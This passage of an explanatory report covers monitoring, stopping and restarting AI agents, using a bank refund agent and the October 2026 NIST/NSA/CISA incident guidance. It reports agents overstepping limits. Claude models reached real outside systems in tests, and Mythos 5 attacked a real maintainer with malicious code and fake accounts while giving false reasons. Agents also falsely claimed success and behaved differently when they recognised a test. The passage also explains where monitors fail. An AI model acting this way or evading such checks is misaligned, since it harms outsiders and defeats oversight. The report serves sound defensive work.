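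People also disagree about the scope of an agent's authority. In a validation sample in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 97% of a judge's verdicts on whether an agent had exceeded its authority. They disagreed when a reviewer read the permission more narrowly than the judge did.

Judges are much worse at detecting some other failures. On tau2-bench, none of the judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* scored above 0.65 at spotting false claims of success, where 0.5 is chance. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83. For the same amount of human review, they found four to eight times as many of these claims as the best judge.

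*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as judges on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small model on about 154,000 further examples, but it improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples. A deployer should therefore expect a judge to be less accurate than it was in testing when an agent fails in a new way.

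Combining methods can catch failures that one method misses. Dubey's judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of cases in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. On the same set of runs, the statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context.

### Nine true alerts among a thousand

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when bad actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are out of scope. A monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

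- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are genuine. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes nearly 34 hours a day. A reviewer who finds nothing in a hundred consecutive alerts will probably start dismissing them.

A second check on each alert can remove most of the false ones. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, the company is left with about 8 true alerts and 50 false ones. These rates are close to Anthropic's results, where the slower review kept about 89% of the overstepping actions the filter had caught and about 5% of its false alarms. The second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first, because a judge that misreads the same requests will confirm the same false alerts.

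Risk-based sampling concentrates monitoring on actions that could do serious harm. Suppose 5,000 of the daily actions pay money, delete records or send data outside the company, and these include 8 of the 10 bad ones. Monitoring only those 5,000 produces about 7 true alerts and 50 false ones.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Bad actions missed a day |
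|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every action | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| Add a second check | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 |
| Monitor only high-risk actions | 7.2 | 50 | 13% | 2.8 |
| High-risk actions with a second check | 6.5 | 2.5 | 72% | 3.5 |

The last arrangement gives a reviewer about nine alerts a day, most of them genuine, but it misses more than a third of the bad actions. That may be acceptable if the missed actions are as minor as an unnecessary calendar lookup, but a missed leak of bank details could do enough harm to outweigh all the review time saved.

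The company also has to check its assumption that only two bad actions a day fall outside the high-risk group. If that assumption is correct, reviewers who examine a random 200 of the other 95,000 actions each day can expect to find one bad action about every eight months. They would learn more for the same effort from complaints, account reconciliations and targeted searches of the logs.

### From an alert to a restriction

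Attendees at NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The bank should decide this for each kind of alert before it switches the monitor on. An unusual refund total can go to the head of payment operations, and a suspected planted instruction to the security team. The marketing manager should not close an alert about refunds made under the manager's own instruction.

An agent can issue hundreds of refunds before anyone reads the alert, so software should take a first step automatically. In a graduated response, that step depends on the strength of the evidence and the possible harm.

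| Signal | Automatic response | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases shifts slightly | Employees check a larger sample | Everything |
| The cumulative sum passes its limit | The refund limit falls from $50 to $20 | Small refunds; larger ones need approval |
| A judge and a second check both find refunds of correct fees | Every refund needs approval | Investigate cases and propose refunds |
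| The agent opens accounts unrelated to its cases | Read-only mode, restricted to the current case | Read that case and draft notes for employees |
| The agent tries to send customers' data to a stranger | Suspension | Nothing |

Read-only mode has to block outgoing messages as well as payments, because an agent that can read accounts and send email can leak what it reads. Full shutdown raises further problems, which the next section covers.

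The share of alerts that are true determines how disruptive an automatic response can be. If every alert triggers a restriction and there are 1,000 false alerts for 9 true ones, the restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 111 times as much harm in a true case as it causes in a false one. With the second check, the ratio falls to about six. A company can therefore reasonably increase sampling after an unconfirmed alert, but should usually confirm the alert before stopping customers' refunds.

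Repeated alerts are stronger evidence of a problem than a single alert. When Claude Code blocks an action, it lets the agent look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Software can sometimes repair the work too. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. This recovered 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% in a control condition with simple retries. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%. The method suits research and drafting, but it does not reverse actions the agent has already taken outside its own record, such as paying a refund.

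The bank can judge the whole arrangement by measuring how long it takes to contain a problem after it begins, a metric that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose for agents. A monitor that detects a fault in one minute provides little protection if the restriction takes effect six hours later.

### Privacy and the limits of each party's view

Detailed logs raise the same privacy problem as records that identify an agent and its user. Removing names may not solve it. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its users. But if a log has too little detail, reviewers cannot tell whether a refund was justified. The bank can store a reference to the customer's record instead of a copy, let reviewers open that record only in response to an alert, and delete routine entries sooner than those under investigation.

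Privacy limits also narrow the evidence. Anthropic compared manual approval with the automated check in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from accounts whose owners had agreed to data use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Both figures exclude customers who keep their data private, perhaps because their work is sensitive.

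Developers and deployers see different parts of the system. The developer knows when the model changed and can notice a fault that affects many customers at once. It may also have access to the model's internal workings, which Dubey concedes are more informative than records of an agent's steps. But it cannot tell whether a bank using the model owed a particular refund. The bank can determine that, but it may not know about a model update or similar failures elsewhere. Neither can see employees who use AI services through personal accounts, a problem attendees raised with NIST.

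Sharing complete logs would fill some of these gaps, but privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent it. A contract can instead require the developer and the bank to share more limited information. The developer could give notice before it changes the model, since the bank may otherwise first learn of the change from a sudden increase in false alarms. The developer could also report faults found at other customers without naming them. In return, the bank could send the model version, the sequence of tools used, the type of failure and the outcome, with no customer data.

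## Stopping, containing and restarting a system

An employee who suspects that the bank's refund agent is paying the wrong people can end its program in seconds, but the payments may continue. Refunds the agent has already requested may be queued, another agent may be acting for it, and software such as Kubernetes normally restarts a program that ends unexpectedly. To stop the agent, staff have to block every way its work can still take effect.

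### What has to stop

| Part | What continues if staff miss it | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Running program | New decisions and tool calls | Ends every copy and turns off automatic restarts |
| Credentials | Use of the agent's tokens and keys by anything that holds them | Stops issuing tokens and makes the payment system reject existing ones |
| Queued and scheduled work | Refunds already requested, and tasks the agent set for tomorrow | Holds the queue, then checks or cancels each item |
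| Sub-agents | Tasks the agent passed to other agents | Revokes every token that derives from the agent's |
| Half-finished transactions | Records that disagree, such as a payment with no matching entry | Completes or reverses each one |

The bank should block the agent at the payment system first, because the block works whatever the agent or its copies do next. Staff can then hold the queue and revoke credentials. They should save the evidence before ending the program, since ending it can erase anything it held only in memory.

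The stop is complete only when the slowest of these routes has closed:

t(stop) = max(t(program), t(credentials), t(queue), t(sub-agents))

Suppose staff end the program in five seconds, its last access token expires after ten minutes, and an employee needs 20 minutes to find and hold the payment queue. The stop therefore takes 20 minutes. If the queue contains 60 refunds of $50 and releases one every 20 seconds, the bank will have paid out all $3,000 by then. A block that also covered queued payments would have saved nearly all of it.

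It is easy to stop an agent but miss its sub-agents. If the bank stops the case agent described earlier, the refund and records agents can keep working with their own tokens. The authorisation server can find and revoke those tokens if each one lists the whole chain of delegation. The server has no control over the outside storage company, so the bank can only refuse further contact and ask the company to stop.

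Staff cannot work out all the details of containing an AI system during an emergency. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list each system's credentials and delegation tokens beforehand. Saul also recommends a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

### Harm from an abrupt stop

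Suppose another agent at the bank moves customers to new accounts after a fraud. It closes the old account, then sets up the customer's regular payments on the new one. One customer has 12 regular payments. A monitor raises an alert, and software stops the agent after it has set up five of them. The other seven, including tomorrow's rent, are not set up on either account. The customer misses the rent because the bank stopped the agent, whether or not the alert was correct.

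Letting the agent finish would prevent missing payments, but only if the alert was false or concerned something minor. If an attacker's email supplied the new account number, finishing would send the customer's money to the attacker. The bank could let the agent complete its current case when the problem is slow service or a rising error rate, and cut it off immediately when staff suspect a hijacking. An employee then has to check the new account and set up the missing payments the same day.

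The order of the steps also affects how much harm a stop can do. If the agent set up all 12 payments before closing the old account, a stop partway through would leave the old payments running. But the compromised account would stay open a little longer, so the bank would have to block other withdrawals from it.

The bank can avoid paying refunds twice after a restart by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment system reject any reference it has already paid. Staff can then rerun an interrupted batch without first working out where it stopped.

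Someone also has to do the agent's work while it is off. At five minutes each, 120 refunds a day take ten hours of staff time. A bank with nobody available will be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone understands the fault.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need the agent's logs and memory, the text it had read, the state of its queue, the versions of its model and instructions, and a record of which credentials it held. If the bank runs each task on a temporary server, someone has to copy these records before the bank deletes the server.

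Reviewing old records can uncover incidents that nobody noticed at the time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling records for an outside evaluator, staff came across transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

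A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would not have found the January incident. Keeping everything creates the privacy problems discussed in the previous section, so a deployer might keep full records longest for agents that can reach outside systems or move money.

### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorised. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

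NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though it notes that the practices may also apply to deployers. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says the practices focus particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. NSA (2026) goes further in its press release and urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. A bank can reasonably borrow from them for a refund agent, although the agencies did not write them for that purpose.

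The table condenses the ten practices and applies each stage to the bank.

| Stage | Practices | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Install a payment block that staff can switch on in seconds, and rehearse using it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Send a test refund that should trigger an alert |
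| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the logs, then close each route in the earlier table |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the failed case with payments disabled |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Contact customers, tell the bank's regulator and publish what other banks could use |

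Much of the first practice is ordinary security, such as least privilege and restricted network access, but some of it is specific to agents. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration errors. The agencies also call for restrictions on persistence mechanisms, which let an agent keep running or return after a stop. A task the agent has scheduled for the next day could be one.

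Two provisions deal directly with stopping an agent. An organisation should write a control policy that sets out its response to defined scenarios, with software that enforces the policy automatically. It should also build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. These provisions are much more specific than the deactivation provision in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The bank still has to choose the scenarios, and could start from the graduated responses in the previous section.

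The agencies also recommend drills. A useful drill would measure how long staff take to close the slowest route, because a test that only ends the program would not cover the queue and the sub-agents.

### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits, explicit or implicit, define the agent's task scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A control incident can occur during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

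A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The same applies to an action caused by a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model. In these cases the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. Similar events at the bank can therefore fall into different categories.

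| Event | Probable classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens unrelated accounts to look for useful background | Control incident | Nobody told it to |
| The agent opens the same accounts because a planted instruction told it to | Cybersecurity incident | An attacker supplied the objective |
| The agent tries to open the accounts, and the access system refuses | Near-miss | The limit held |
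| The agent copies another agent's way around a limit | Control incident | The other agent was neither the operator nor an adversary |
| The agent refunds correct fees because the marketing manager told it to keep customers | Neither | The bank's own employee gave the instruction |

The first two events can produce identical tool calls. To tell them apart, investigators must trace where the objective came from, so they need the text the agent read as well as the actions it took. That text may be weeks old if the agent saved a planted instruction to its memory, and a summary of a long task may have left out the source.

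Some events have mixed causes. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to open one account and the agent opens 300. The attacker directed the first step, but perhaps not the rest. A developer might also want to blame an attacker, while a deployer with a poor email filter might want to blame the model. Logs that neither company can alter would help to establish the cause.

Staff should stop the agent before they work out whether it followed an injected instruction or acted without one, since the first steps are the same either way. To repair the system after an injection, the bank needs to keep outside text away from the agent's decisions. If the agent acted without instruction, the bank may need to narrow its access or use a different model.

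### Why older incident definitions fit poorly

The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident starts with an event that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority". That wording fits a thief who breaks into the payment system, but it applies awkwardly to the refund agent, which has the bank's authority to issue refunds and can do harm with valid credentials.

The definition could still cover some such cases, because it includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies. A wrong refund might qualify, but only if the bank had a written policy before the event that the agent may refund only mistaken fees.

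NIST, NSA and CISA call an event a control incident if an AI system is its source, and a cybersecurity incident if an information system is its target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes a payment or moves machinery without authorisation.

*AI Incident Management*, a May presentation by two NIST staff members (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had drawn a similar distinction, separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by an AI system's misuse or malfunction. Prompt injection belongs to the first group and specification gaming to the second. The working definition of the second group requires harm, while the October definition of a control incident does not. An agent that escapes its limits and damages nothing would therefore count only under the October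 definition.

The May wording suits the marketing manager's case better because it covers harm from the development or use of an AI system as well as from malfunction. The bank's loss could qualify even though the agent followed an instruction. However, Raunak and Cihon proposed concentrating on national security and public safety, so mistaken refunds would be a low priority.

They presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May that drew more than 400 people. The resulting report, IR 8621, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guideline on incident response, explore new resources for model developers, and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibilities. The report records participants'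 views and gaps in current practice, so a bank cannot use it as a tested procedure. Until NIST settles the division of responsibilities, the bank's contract with its developer has to state who stops what.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a control incident in July 2026 while measuring what agents could do in a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters.

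AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one in the 79 runs with other models.

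In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but still treats the incident as serious.

AISI then tested whether better information would have changed the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited a summary of the agent's work from just before a key step and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

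That instruction clearly helped, but a bank should not rely on a message in an agent's context to stop the agent. The researchers put the instruction in the summary of earlier work, so they did not measure how the model would respond to the same words from a user or in its standing instructions. Because the conditions were permissive, the rate of 10 runs in 122 is also not an estimate of how often deployed agents misbehave.

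Other models showed a similar gap between their statements and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. Its result is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

A list of permitted internet addresses would have limited whom the agents could reach. Real-time monitoring of their actions might have caught the problem before data transfers revealed it. But a monitor that trusts an agent's explanations can miss such behaviour. Mythos 5, for example, often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. The hour AISI took to contain the incident is counted from discovery, so it does not show how long the agents had been acting against outsiders.

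### People outside the organisation

The software maintainer had not agreed to take part in AISI's test and could not switch off the agent. Parnes (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December), that the October guidance leaves the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed.

The guidance addresses outsiders in places. Practice 8 calls for coordination with affected parties, and the second practice includes channels for third parties to report incidents. A maintainer who suspected that an agent had made a strange submission could use such a channel to alert the agent's operator.

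Parnes still has a point, because an outsider depends on the operator to follow voluntary guidance. The outsider also has to know whom to contact, which is difficult when an agent uses fake accounts. Operators also can't notify anyone of an incident until they detect it. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four incidents, but it didn't find the January incident until August, so it could not have told the affected party before then.

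A deployer can reduce this dependence by making its agents identify themselves and give a contact address in messages to outsiders. That would help with honest mistakes, but not with an agent that hides its identity. In that case, the deployer would need its own network records to find out whom the agent had contacted.

### Conditions for restarting

Before restarting an agent, the organisation should find the cause, change the limits that failed, retest the controls and have a named person authorise the restart.

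Suppose the refund agent paid an attacker because of a planted instruction. The bank has to establish how the instruction arrived and whether the agent saved it. If staff restart the agent with the same memory, it may follow the instruction again. They should restore its memory and instructions from before the incident and issue new credentials.

Restoring the old system also restores the weakness, so the bank has to change something. It might block payments while the agent is handling an outside email, as suggested earlier.

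*The tests.* Staff should repeat the case that failed, with payments disabled, and test the stop procedure too. One success proves little if the fault is rare. If a fault occurs in a share p of cases and the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a remaining fault occurs as often as the one in AISI's runs (10 in 122), it takes 36 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If it affects one refund in a thousand, it takes 2,995 tests, or about 25 days of the agent's normal work. The tests also have to resemble the cases in which the fault appeared.

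The person who approves the restart needs to know what remains uncertain and be accountable for the result. Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have informed them of the risks. At the bank, the approver could be the head of payment operations. The marketing manager would be a poor choice because the marketing department benefits from the refunds.

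AISI followed some of these steps when it restarted its own testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and publicly committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. About nine weeks after the incident, it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI had published its conditions in August, outsiders could check its later account against them.

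AISI resumed most testing three weeks before it published its findings on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. An organisation may never fully explain a model's behaviour, so requiring a complete explanation before every restart is too strict. It can restart without one if the new limits would contain a repeat of the failure, whatever its cause. The bank could start by allowing ten refunds a day, each approved by an employee, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. At $50 a refund, a complete failure would cost at most $500 a day, even if the employee approved every request without reading it.
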